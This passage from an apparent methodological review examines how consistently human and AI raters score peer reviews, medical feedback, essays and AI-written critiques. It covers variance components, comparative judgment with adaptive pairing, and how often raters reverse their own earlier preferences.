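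Evaluators therefore do weight the criteria differently, but this is probably not the main reason they disagree. Under the variance model, a reviewer's overall rating differs from the average evaluator's by about .84 points on average. Most of that error seems to arise before evaluators combine the criteria, when they decide whether the review shows an understanding of the paper or supports its own claims. This fits the finding that they disagreed as often about the four criteria as about the overall score. A fixed rule for combining criterion scores would remove the differences in weighting, but not the noise in those scores.

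Fitting a separate function for each kind of evaluator did not improve the predictions, so authors seem to value much the same qualities in a review as other evaluators do. They differ more in whether they think a particular review of their own paper has those qualities.

### How consistent is a reviewer from one paper to the next?

The NeurIPS model concerns single reviews, but a developer comparing critics needs to know how much *critics* differ. *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998) provides some evidence on this for human critics. Over three and a half years, editors at a medical journal rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale of 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation was .44 for reviewers, .24 for editors and .12 for manuscripts.

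An intraclass correlation is normally read directly as a share of variance, so the .44 means that the reviewer accounts for 44% of the variance in ratings. The abstract gives 20%, which looks like a mistake. That figure is close to .44 squared (.19), but squaring is for ordinary correlations, where it gives the share of variance that one variable explains in another.

Here the reviewer is the critic, so that share is signal when ranking critics. The difference between 44% and 20% is large in practice. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an editor who wanted a reliability of .80 for each reviewer's average would need about five rated reviews per reviewer if the share were 44%, and 16 if it were 20%.

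Even so, .44 may overstate how much reviewers differ. Editors usually know who wrote a review, and they may score it higher if the reviewer has a good reputation. If an editor tends to use the same reviewers again, the editor's leniency also gets counted as a difference between reviewers. The three coefficients add up to .80, which would leave only 20% for everything else if they came from one model. That seems implausibly low next to the 50% residual at NeurIPS, so the researchers may have calculated each coefficient separately, in which case the three shares overlap.

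The study also does not show whether two editors would agree about the same review. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) lists all three coefficients under inter-rater reliability, but the .44 describes how similar the scores were for different reviews written by the same reviewer.

The scores editors give reviewers may also drift. *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, describes a 14-year study in which most reviewers at one journal received lower scores over time. Either worse reviews or higher expectations among editors could explain the decline, and an average over many years does not show which.

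### Instruments for scoring reviews

Journals have tried to make ratings more consistent by giving editors standard questions. Superchi and colleagues found 24 tools for assessing reviews of biomedical papers. None came with a definition of quality, and 16 had no instructions for choosing a score. Of the 18 tools with several questions, 11 covered how detailed or thorough the comments were, and one covered whether the reviewer had commented on the statistics.

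Researchers have used the Review Quality Instrument in more randomised trials than any of the others. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) reproduces its questions, which include whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question and the originality of the paper. The top score for originality, 5, goes to a reviewer who "discussed extensively with references". A reviewer who argued at length, with references, that an original paper was unoriginal could therefore get the top score.

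Superchi and colleagues report that the instrument's inter-rater reliability in the original study was a weighted kappa of .83. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close. In a later trial, two editors' kappas for individual questions ranged from .38 to .67. The drop may come from new users, a different set of reviews, or measuring agreement on each question separately, but it is a reason not to rely on a figure from the study that introduced an instrument.

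Simple scales can do about as well. In *Quality Assessment of Reviewers’ Reports Using a Simple Instrument* (Landkroon and colleagues, 2006), three editors scored 247 reviews on a five-point scale, with an intraclass correlation of .62 between editors. By contrast, Superchi and colleagues cite a tool whose intraclass correlation ranged from −4.5 to .99 over 11 manuscripts. A value of −4.5, which cannot be read as a share of variance, can arise when the estimated differences between reviews are smaller than the noise. It mostly shows that the calculation had too few ratings.

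In *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, Love, Messman and colleagues describe a five-point rubric they wrote for a medical education journal. The top score was for a review good enough to serve as the editors' final evaluation of the paper. The senior editor and one of three associates independently scored 90 reviews. Their scores matched on 37.8% of the reviews, differed by one point on 47.8%, and differed by two or more points on the rest, about one in seven. The rank correlation was .70. At that level, two editors should put a pair of reviews in the same order about 75% of the time, compared with 63% under the NeurIPS model.

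The rubric alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the NeurIPS scale also described every point. The editors all worked on the same journal, and they compared scores and rewrote the rubric after the first 14 manuscripts. The senior editor always gave one of the two scores, so the study measures how well three colleagues matched one person's standard. Thousands of volunteers who never discussed their scores would likely agree less.

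Love and colleagues also report that reviewers whose reviews were rated higher were more likely to have recommended the decision the editors eventually made. They take this as evidence that the ratings are valid. But the same editors rated the reviews and made the decisions, so they may have preferred reviews they agreed with.

### Feedback for trainee doctors

Medical educators have done proper G studies of written feedback and found much higher coefficients. Canadian hospitals ask supervisors to write short comments on trainees' work, and researchers there developed the Quality of Assessment for Learning (QuAL) score to rate these comments. It gives up to three points for evidence about the trainee's performance, one for suggesting an improvement and one for linking the suggestion to the behaviour described.

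*Validity evidence for the Quality of Assessment for Learning score* (Woods, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divided 24 raters into four panels, each with two trainees, two academic advisers and two members of the committees that decide on trainees' progress. Each panel scored a different set of 13 comments. In the table, severity includes differences between the three types of rater as well as between individuals.

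| Panel | Comment | Severity | Disagreement and other error | Dependability with six raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 10% | 38% | .86 |
| 2 | 71% | 7% | 22% | .91 |
| 3 | 42% | 15% | 43% | .79 |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 25% | .95 |

The comment's share of the variance is also the dependability of a single rater's score, which therefore ranged from .42 to .75. Woods and colleagues report higher figures, from .72 to .94, for reliability "from one rater to any other potential rater". Their variance components give those figures if three ratings are averaged, one from each group, so the figures seem to describe a panel of three raters rather than a single rater.

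The three groups read feedback for different purposes, but they hardly differed in which comments they scored highly. The interaction between group and comment accounted for at most 7% of the variance. Separate standards for each type of user would therefore have made little difference here, though that may be because the QuAL score measures what a comment contains and not whether it is useful to the rater.

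Choo, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality of Assessment for Learning score for evaluating written feedback*, repeated the exercise with 50 comments on trainee anaesthetists and attributed 92% of the variance in scores to differences between the comments. That figure is hard to rely on because the published shares add up to 105%. The correlations between pairs of raters are more informative. Kendall's tau, which is the share of comment pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ranged from .66 to .79. Ignoring ties, any two of the four raters therefore disagreed on the order of at most 17% of pairs, compared with about 30% at NeurIPS.

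Committee members and medical students also gave similar QuAL scores, but committee members gave lower scores than the students did when asked whether the trainee would have found the comment useful. Having raters count features instead of judging usefulness seems to have removed this difference in severity.

Other medical rating tools are similarly reliable. *Assessing the quality of supervisors' completed clinical evaluation reports* introduced the CCERR scale, which had a reliability of .82 when 55 raters assessed 18 reports. According to *Faculty Development*, a study that used the scale, two physicians per report are enough for adequate reliability. *Development of and Preliminary Validity Evidence for the EFeCT Feedback Scoring Tool* reports intraclass correlations of .89 to .94 in sessions with three to six raters. If these correlations are for the average of all raters in a session,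 a single rater's reliability would be between about .57 and .84.

Part of the advantage comes from the choice of comments. Woods and colleagues deliberately included both short and long ones, divided at 20 words, and Choo and colleagues did much the same. A five-word comment can hardly contain evidence, a suggestion and a link between them, so raters easily agree that it deserves a low score. A random sample might have varied less in length.

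The questions also don't cover whether a comment is true, which is the hardest part of judging a critique. The raters could not judge this because they had not watched the trainees at work. A supervisor who advised a trainee to correct a mistake that never happened could earn full marks, as long as the comment was detailed and the advice matched it.

### Which results should hold for AI-written critiques

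Raters probably also agree more on whether an AI-written critique has particular features than on how good it is, since ratings of AI feedback on stories followed the same pattern. Developers can expect coefficients closer to the medical ones if they ask whether a critique names a specific flaw and proposes a fix, and closer to the NeurIPS figures if they ask how good it is. In the second case, about a third of the variance in a single rating would come from differences between the critiques.

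That third could easily be smaller for AI-written critiques. The human reviews at NeurIPS probably ranged from short and dismissive to very insightful, whereas critiques from one capable model tend to be similar in length, tone and thoroughness. If the variance in quality were half as large and the noise stayed the same, the single-rater coefficient for ranking would fall from .41 to .25, and reaching .80 would take 12 raters instead of six. The noise might also be greater, because many of the NeurIPS evaluators had written or reviewed the paper, while a contractor often sees the answer under critique for the first time.

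Callaham and colleagues' .44 is even less likely to apply to AI critics, because it depends on how much 395 reviewers differed from each other, and two versions of one model may differ far less. If differences between critics accounted for 5% of the variance in ratings, a developer would need about 76 rated critiques from each critic, rather than five, to reach a reliability of .80, even with a different task and rater for each critique. The developer would need fewer if the same raters scored both critics' critiques of the same answers.

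Feature-based instruments are also less informative when nearly every critique has the features they measure. A language model can be told to include evidence and a suggestion in every critique, and a QuAL score would then do little to distinguish its critiques and would still miss their errors. A study in *Education Research* used the QuAL and EFeCT scores to compare a language model's feedback with that of neurology teachers. Two experts scored each piece of feedback without knowing who or what had written it, and a medical education consultant separately checked the model's feedback for accuracy, which neither score covers.

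## What essay scoring shows about raters and tasks

A developer comparing critics needs to know how much the critics' scores depend on which answers they critiqued. Studies of human reviewers provide little evidence about this, because different reviewers mostly review different papers. Examiners have better data, because they often have the same people write on several prompts and have several raters score the essays. The essay corresponds to the critique, the writer to the critic, and the prompt to the answer being critiqued.

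People were dividing marking error by source long before generalizability theory. Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues (2016), in *A Century of Grading Research*, trace the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 distinguished errors due to chance, to differences between examiners, and to treating a candidate's answers as representative of their ability.

### Two papers and 142 teachers

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott published the marks that 142 high-school teachers had given to the same two English papers. The probable errors were 4.0 and 4.8 points out of 100, which means about half of the marks for each paper fell within 4 or 5 points of the centre. Starch and Elliott were more struck by the extremes. They found it "almost shocking" that marks for one paper could differ by 35 or 40 points, as *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) recounts. Twenty-two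 teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed.

The range makes the disagreement look worse than the probable error does because a range grows with the number of raters. A probable error of 4.0 to 4.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 to 7 points, and 142 marks from a normal distribution that wide would typically span 31 to 37 points. Most pairs of teachers would have differed by much less.

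Because the study used only two papers, it also couldn't show how consistently teachers rank essays. Some later studies found that they rank them quite consistently. In Shriner's 1930 study, 25 English teachers each marked 25 exam papers, and the median correlation between one teacher's marks and the average was .917, which implies a correlation of about .83 between two teachers. Lauterbach reported in 1928 that teachers' marks for the same paper varied a lot but still ranked students reliably, which would happen if the teachers differed mainly in severity.

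In 1913, Starch tried to separate the causes of disagreement using the marks ten instructors gave to ten exam papers by first-year English students. Brookhart and colleagues report that he attributed 2.2 points of probable error to teachers' inability to tell similar papers apart, 2.1 to the different weights they gave to content and form, and only 1.0 to differences in their general standards. These parts add up to about his total of 5.4, but independent errors combine as squares, so the breakdown is only a rough guide. Still, correcting for differences in general standards would probably have left most of the disagreement.

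### Readers who value different things

By the early 1950s, some test developers had nearly given up on essays. *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, a report from the American test developer Educational Testing Service (ETS), compared the state of essay testing to "a stone wall blocking future progress".

Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, asked whether readers disagreed at random or belonged to groups with different standards. They analysed the correlations between the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. Most of the agreement came from a standard that all the readers shared. They also found three weak groupings, which they thought might be due to chance.

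Diederich, French and Carlton repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). Their 53 readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They graded 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale, with no agreed standard. The median correlation between pairs of readers was .31, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades.

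At a correlation of .31, two readers would prefer the same paper in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ranking the papers with a reliability of .80 would take nine readers.

Diederich and colleagues concluded that more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences. Most of the remaining differences in standards came from five "schools of thought", which gave most weight respectively to ideas, organisation, mechanics such as spelling and grammar, wording, and personal style. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply reflect the readers' professions.

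The average grade from all 53 readers would have had a reliability of about .96, even though the readers disagreed about what makes writing good. A second panel with the same mix of readers would have produced nearly the same ranking, but a panel of people who cared mostly about ideas might not have. Rankings of critiques could also depend on the mix of raters if some care most about accuracy and others about tone.

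### What training, rubrics and second raters change

Diederich's team gave the readers no guidance, to see how people grade without controls. Raters can agree much more closely under controlled conditions. In a recent study of Chinese-language essays, described below, two trained raters' scores had correlations of about .75 and .85 on single prompts. Much of the difference from Diederich's .31 probably comes from training and shared scoring rules, but the two raters were also more alike than Diederich's readers and scored different kinds of text.

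Some early experiments kept the same raters but changed the scoring method. In a 1915 study of 12 teachers and 24 school compositions, Starch forced each teacher's marks into five categories with fixed proportions, and the average variation between teachers fell from 4.2 points to 2.8. The drop is partly arithmetic, because a teacher who must give as many top marks as everyone else can't be severe overall. In Ashbaugh's 1924 study, 55 people grading an arithmetic paper agreed more after they had discussed it and decided how many points each problem should get. They had already graded the same paper, so they might have agreed less on a new one.

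Training raters in a common vocabulary may do little to make their scores agree if they can still choose how to weigh the criteria. Brimi studied teachers who had spent 16 hours learning a system that divides writing into traits such as ideas, organisation and voice. They all graded the same student essay, using rubrics they had devised themselves. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it scores from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi acknowledges that teachers' views on abortion may have affected their grades. With only one essay, the study doesn't show whether the teachers would have ranked several essays similarly.

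An agreed rubric can make raters more consistent by having them score something easier to recognise but less important, as with the feature-based scores for medical feedback. Brimi cites Kahn's study of 15 teachers who had written a common rubric and exchanged papers to make their grading fairer. Kahn criticised the rubric for rewarding a rigid five-paragraph form more than the quality of the ideas.

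Another approach is to show raters an example. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, gave raters an average text for each prompt and told them it was worth 100 points. A text twice as good should get 200, and a text half as good should get 50. Depending on the prompt, reliability averaged between .49 and .68 for single raters and between .73 and .86 for three-rater panels. On persuasive letters, experienced teachers varied less in severity than student teachers did, but their scores were hardly better indicators of which children wrote well in general.

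Exam boards also use double marking, in which two people score the same work. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models (2007)* cites a 1971 finding by Lucas that adding a second marker improves reliability most and each further marker adds less. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this pattern. Starting from a correlation of .31, a second marker raises reliability to .47 and a third to .57.

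Routine double marking can also supply data for a G study, although the pairs of markers usually overlap irregularly. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, adapted the usual calculations to such data from British exams. Developers could try something similar if they ask several contractors to rate a small share of their critiques, as Saunders and colleagues did.

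### Why one essay is a poor measure of a writer

Even if raters agreed perfectly about an essay, their scores would not show how well its writer would do on another prompt. The size of this problem became clear when schools began replacing multiple-choice questions with practical tasks.

In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) compared five tests in which people did several practical tasks and more than one rater scored each performance. For example, schoolchildren investigated which paper towel absorbed the most water, and Marine Corps riflemen set up a helicopter landing zone. The Californian science test in the table is the one that Brennan analyses.

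| Test | People | Variance from person-by-task interaction | Coefficient with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | .15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| Californian science | 120 | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | .19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | .12 | 35 |

In all five tests, the largest source of error was that different people did well on different tasks, while differences between raters were negligible. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough.

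Supporters of practical tests objected that the tasks came from too broad a subject or weren't similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that the interaction was large even for six nearly identical tasks, in which students worked out what was inside sealed boxes by connecting them to an electric circuit. Making tasks more alike could also make them less representative of the subject.

The finding that raters hardly matter is less likely to carry over to essays, because the military examiners marked each step of a task as right or wrong. That is closer to checking whether a critique mentions a known bug than to judging the critique's overall quality.

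Bouwer and colleagues had 67 Dutch children, aged 11 and 12, write on 12 prompts, three each for persuasive letters, argumentative essays, adventure stories and personal stories. Panels of three student teachers scored each text, using the average texts described above. The last column of the table gives each component's counterpart in a study of critics.

| Source | Share of variance | Counterpart for critics |
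|---|---|---|
| Student | 10.0% | Some critics are better in general |
| Genre | 11.4% | All critics score higher on some kinds of answer, such as code |
| Student by genre | 4.0% | A critic is better at some kinds of answer |
| Prompt within genre | 1.7% | All critics score higher on a particular answer |
| Student by prompt | 19.1% | A critic does unusually well on a particular answer |
| Rater within prompt | 18.1% | Raters differ in severity |
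| Student by rater, and other error | 35.7% | Raters disagree about a particular critique, or make slips |

Only a tenth of the variance in single scores came from differences in children's general writing ability. The 11.4% of variance attributed to genre is hard to interpret. Each prompt's average text was set at 100 points, which should have removed most differences in difficulty, so the genre effect may partly reflect which texts the researchers chose as average.

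Bouwer and colleagues estimate that prompts and genres account for twice as much variance as raters, and recommend adding more prompts before adding more raters. Their estimate leaves out the largest variance component (35.7%). Much of that component may come from raters disagreeing about particular texts, so raters could matter at least as much as prompts.

The recommendation is right anyway if the number of ratings is limited, for the same reason that spreading ratings over more answers helps when ranking critics. These coefficients for ranking the children are calculated from the components above, and all use 24 ratings per child spread evenly over the four genres.

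| Texts per child | Raters per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | .58 |
| 12 | 2 | .71 |
| 24 | 1 | .75 |

Even an unlimited number of raters could raise the coefficient for four texts only to .63.

### Human and AI raters of Chinese essays

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, estimated the same kinds of components for human and AI raters of the same texts. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, for tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which lets high-school students earn college credit. Two human raters from the exam programme and seven AI models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models, all since superseded, ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models used the official rubric and examples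 that had already been scored.

| Variance component | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .286 | .504 | .345 | .345 |
| Task | .090 | .103 | .037 | .000 |
| Rater | .091 | .096 | .036 | .000 |
| Student by task | .093 | .297 | .130 | .433 |
| Student by rater | .059 | .054 | .094 | .021 |
| Task by rater | .000 | .004 | .070 | .188 |
| Student by task by rater, and error | .068 | .088 | .311 | .396 |
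| **Coefficient with one task and one rater** | | | | |
| For performance on that task | .750 | .850 | .540 | .651 |
| For performance on other tasks too | .566 | .535 | .392 | .289 |

The first coefficient estimates the correlation between two raters who score the same task. By this measure, both kinds of rater were more reliable on emails than on stories. But email scores were worse at predicting how a student would do on another task of the same type, because students' performance varied more from one email to the next. An exam designer who looked only at agreement between raters would have wrongly chosen emails over stories.

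The AI models were less reliable than the human raters mainly because they disagreed about particular texts. The component for this disagreement was .311 for stories and .396 for emails, compared with .068 and .088 for the human raters. The models differed little in average severity, but some were harsher on one task and more lenient on another.

The comparison doesn't show that people are generally more reliable than AI. Both people had trained for this exam, while the seven models came from three companies and several generations. A group of people as varied as Diederich's would probably have agreed less, and seven current models might agree more. Many of the components are also very uncertain because there were only 30 students, two human raters and two tasks of each type.

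Song and colleagues estimate that two stories and two emails per student, scored by two raters, would give a generalizability coefficient of .81 with human raters and .71 with AI raters. A single human rater would need four stories and four emails per student to reach .80. Both human designs use eight ratings per student. Doubling the tasks barely improves reliability when only one person scores them, because that rater's lasting preferences for certain students' writing do not average out. Having a different person score each of the eight texts would avoid this problem and give a coefficient of about .89, based on the study's variance components.

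Panels of one person and two models were more reliable than panels of three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model made the scores less reliable. The simple average then gave two-thirds of the weight to the models, which were the noisier raters. Developers who mix human and AI ratings of critiques could avoid this by choosing the weights instead of weighting every rater equally.

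### Comparative judgment

Instead of giving marks, raters can look at pairs of essays and choose the better one in each. In this method, called comparative judgment, a statistical model uses all the choices to place the essays on a single scale. If essays A and B have qualities a and b, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

which is the Elo formula with a different unit. As with side-by-side ratings of critiques, raters' severity cancels out.

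Across 49 assessments, the method took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of .70, and 26 to 37 to reach .90. Each comparison involves two pieces, so ranking 100 essays would take 500 to 700 comparisons for .70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for .90.

These figures use scale separation reliability, which is calculated as

(V(estimates) − average squared standard error) / V(estimates).

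V(estimates) is the variance of the essays' estimated qualities. The formula subtracts the variance that the model attributes to noise and treats the rest as real differences, so its result is too high if the model underestimates the noise. According to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, this can happen when raters have different standards. The model assumes one scale of quality, but Diederich's readers did not share one. Based on simulations, the paper recommends 41 comparisons per item, but it notes that the number depends on how many items there are and how much they vary.

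High reliability also doesn't guarantee that comparisons measure the same thing as rubric scores. Comparisons of argumentative essays by American high-school students had a reported reliability of about .89 but correlated only about .66 with rubric scores. Noise in the rubric scores may partly explain the lower correlation.

Some platforms tried to save effort by pairing essays adaptively, using earlier results to match essays of similar quality. Comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one provides little information because the result is predictable. When 23 teachers and examiners used this method on 564 geography essays, the reported reliability was .97. Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment challenged such claims in his 2015 paper *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*. Researchers had often reported that the method was more reliable than ordinary marking,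 but Bramley's simulations showed that adaptive pairing could substantially inflate the reliability coefficient.

If all the essays were equally good and raters chose at random, half of the essays would win their first comparison by luck. The adaptive system would rate these essays higher and pair them with one another, so those that won again would seem to have beaten strong opponents. The losers would also be paired with one another, and those that lost again would seem to have lost to weak opponents. After a few rounds, the estimates would be widely spread, and the reliability formula would treat much of that spread as real differences in quality. Random pairing gives every essay a similar mix of opponents, so lucky results are less likely to compound.

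Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing on real English exam essays. They also had raters compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays to measure how much adaptive pairing stretched the scale. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement (2024)* reports that concerns about inflated reliability led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgment, stopped exploring an adaptive system. The paper also warns that the bias can change the order of the essays, and that existing statistical corrections do not fully remove it.

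*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* is much more sympathetic to the method, but it also accepts that adaptive pairing had a problem under certain conditions. So the main remaining disagreement is whether a better algorithm can still reduce the number of comparisons without biasing the reliability estimate. A reported reliability of .97 from adaptive pairing is weak evidence unless a second group of raters produces a similar ranking.

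Raters would most naturally compare two critiques of the same answer. Four critiques form only six pairs, so giving each critique 12 comparisons would take four raters per pair, or 24 choices in total. Critiques of different answers would still lack a common scale unless raters also compared critiques across answers, which would require understanding both answers. Comparing *critics* is easier, because the same critics can critique many of the same answers. A developer who chose which critics to compare based on their current ratings should check the reported reliability with fresh comparisons.

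### How far the comparison with critiques holds

The case for using more tasks is stronger for AI critics than for students. A student on the AP exam has 15 minutes for each text, whereas a language model can critique another answer in much less time. Reusing the same few answers also saves raters little time, because each additional rater has to read and understand an answer even if someone else has already rated critiques of it. The exception is when suitable answers are scarce, for example because experts have to plant or document a flaw in each one.

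Developers can also test whether the critic-by-task component comes from a critic being consistently good on some answers or just lucky with a single sample. In one of the school science studies, 26 students did two tasks in May and again in October. General skill accounted for 4% of the variance and the student-by-task interaction for 32%, while 59% came from students doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. A critic's output also varies between attempts, but a developer can ask a model for 20 critiques of the same answer without it learning or remembering anything between attempts.

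It is unknown whether the critic-by-task component is as large as the student-by-task component. Students know different topics, while two language models trained on similar data may find the same answers hard to critique. This would make the critic-by-task component smaller, but it would also reduce the difference between the critics that the developer is trying to detect.

The comparison with essay scoring is weakest when raters must judge whether a critique is true. Raters can judge much of an essay's quality, such as its organisation and style, from the text itself, and they need to understand the prompt only once because all the essays respond to it. A critique makes claims about another piece of work. The objection that 2032 is not a leap year is as clear and specific as the objection about 2100, but it is false, and training raters to use a rubric won't help them see that. A rubric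 can only help them decide how many marks to deduct for a false claim once they have noticed it. Essay scoring can therefore suggest how to make raters' standards more alike, but it is less useful for dealing with differences in their knowledge.

Even raters who know the facts may disagree. When Starch and Elliott repeated their study with a geometry paper in 1913, the probable error was 7.5 points, larger than for either English paper. The 138 mathematics teachers presumably knew which answers were right, but they still had to decide how much credit to give a flawed proof. Raters of the century-year critique must similarly decide how to weigh its true and false claims.

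## The same raters, and the same studies, a second time

A teacher who gives a flawed proof 60 points today might give it 70 next month. Ratings from a single session can't show this, so researchers have to have the same people rate the same work again.

### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers rarely check whether raters give the same item the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with their own earlier labels. Most of those that gave an interval had repeated the items within the same session, when raters might still remember their answers. Two of the papers compared intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

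Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time on average, while two different workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time.

These two figures are related. Suppose a rater who is asked about the same two critiques many times, without remembering earlier answers, picks critique A with probability p. Two of that rater's answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If every rater has the same p of .8, each of them will contradict themselves 32% of the time, and any two of them will also disagree 32% of the time, although their opinions are identical. If p varies between raters, they disagree more than that:

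disagreement between raters = disagreement with oneself + 2V(p),

where V(p) is the variance of p across raters, averaged over the items. So two raters can't, on average, agree more often than each agrees with themselves. The exception is when everyone's opinion shifts between sessions, because two people rating in the same week may then agree more than either does with their own answer from a month before.

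The same reasoning works with more than two labels, so it can be applied to the crowd workers.

| Task | Two workers disagree | A worker contradicts their earlier label | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
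| Does this phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

By this calculation, about three-quarters of the apparent disagreement between people came from individuals changing their own answers. The proportion may be different for critiques. The researchers deliberately chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, and only 16 of the 30 workers who started finished both rounds. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so the inconsistency didn't come from just a few careless workers.

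The raters who compared critiques for Saunders and colleagues agreed with each other about 75% of the time. The formula implies that, unless everyone's opinions were shifting, these raters would have contradicted themselves in anywhere from zero to about 25% of comparisons.

### Asking again which AI response is better

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a re-test that is closer to comparing critiques. People compared two AI responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Some of the other 32% were probably not reversals, because people could also answer that the responses were about the same.

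People who had called a response "much better" chose it again in 73.9% of 46 comparisons, while those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 58.6% of 29. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance in samples this small.

Some apparent preferences may not exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. It found 683 pairs of identical or very similar items scored by the same person, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person saw "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

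The researchers classified 44 large differences on identical items. They attributed 25 to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give when asked about something they have no opinion on, and another 14 to people judging the same response by different standards at different times. Both seem possible with critiques. A rater choosing between two equally trivial nitpicks may have no preference to report, and a rater comparing the two leap-year critiques may care most about accuracy one day and importance the next. But the classification relies on the researchers' interpretation of the scores, and a careless click could look the same as a non-attitude.

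A rater may also change only part of a judgment. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The second time, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. A rater of critiques might similarly notice the same problems both times but judge their seriousness differently. The study had only one expert, so it can't show how common this is.

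### Switched choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their recorded choice has been changed. Fifty participants each made 20 comparisons of AI responses and were asked to justify some of their choices. Four times per participant, the page asking for the justification showed the response they had rejected and presented it as the one they had selected. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 switches.

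One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

This does not mean that 91% of preferences are unstable. The page showed one response without its original label, so participants had to remember which one they had picked. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close, so they may also have had little reason to care. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was the wrong one. Nine people who never did so described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards.

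The experiment is better evidence about written explanations. When participants didn't notice a switch, their justifications were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. CriticGPT's contractors also had to explain their ratings. Reviewers could use such explanations to find factual mistakes, but a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the contractor would make the same choice again.

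### Drift from one session to the next

Raters' standards can also drift, which moves many ratings in the same direction. Suppose contractors score all of one critic's critiques in the first week and all of another's in the fourth, and become 0.3 points stricter in between. If the two critics are equally good, the first will appear 0.3 points better, however many critiques the contractors score. Scoring both critics' critiques of an answer together removes this error, but the comparison can still shift if raters change what they value.

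Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found signs of such a change in people's moral choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons spread over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from the person's own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If someone makes their usual choice with probability p, two of their answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so these rates correspond to self-agreement of roughly 89% and 68%. Answers were less stable on comparisons with more considerations on each side.

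Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models from two sessions was slightly lower the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −.12). Among the people who answered repeated questions most consistently, choices came to depend on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time (correlations of −.23 and −.19 in two groups).

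This could have happened because people got tired and stopped considering everything. They could also have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers would be better. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Slower answers were somewhat less stable than quick ones, which suggests that inattention wasn't the only cause of inconsistency.

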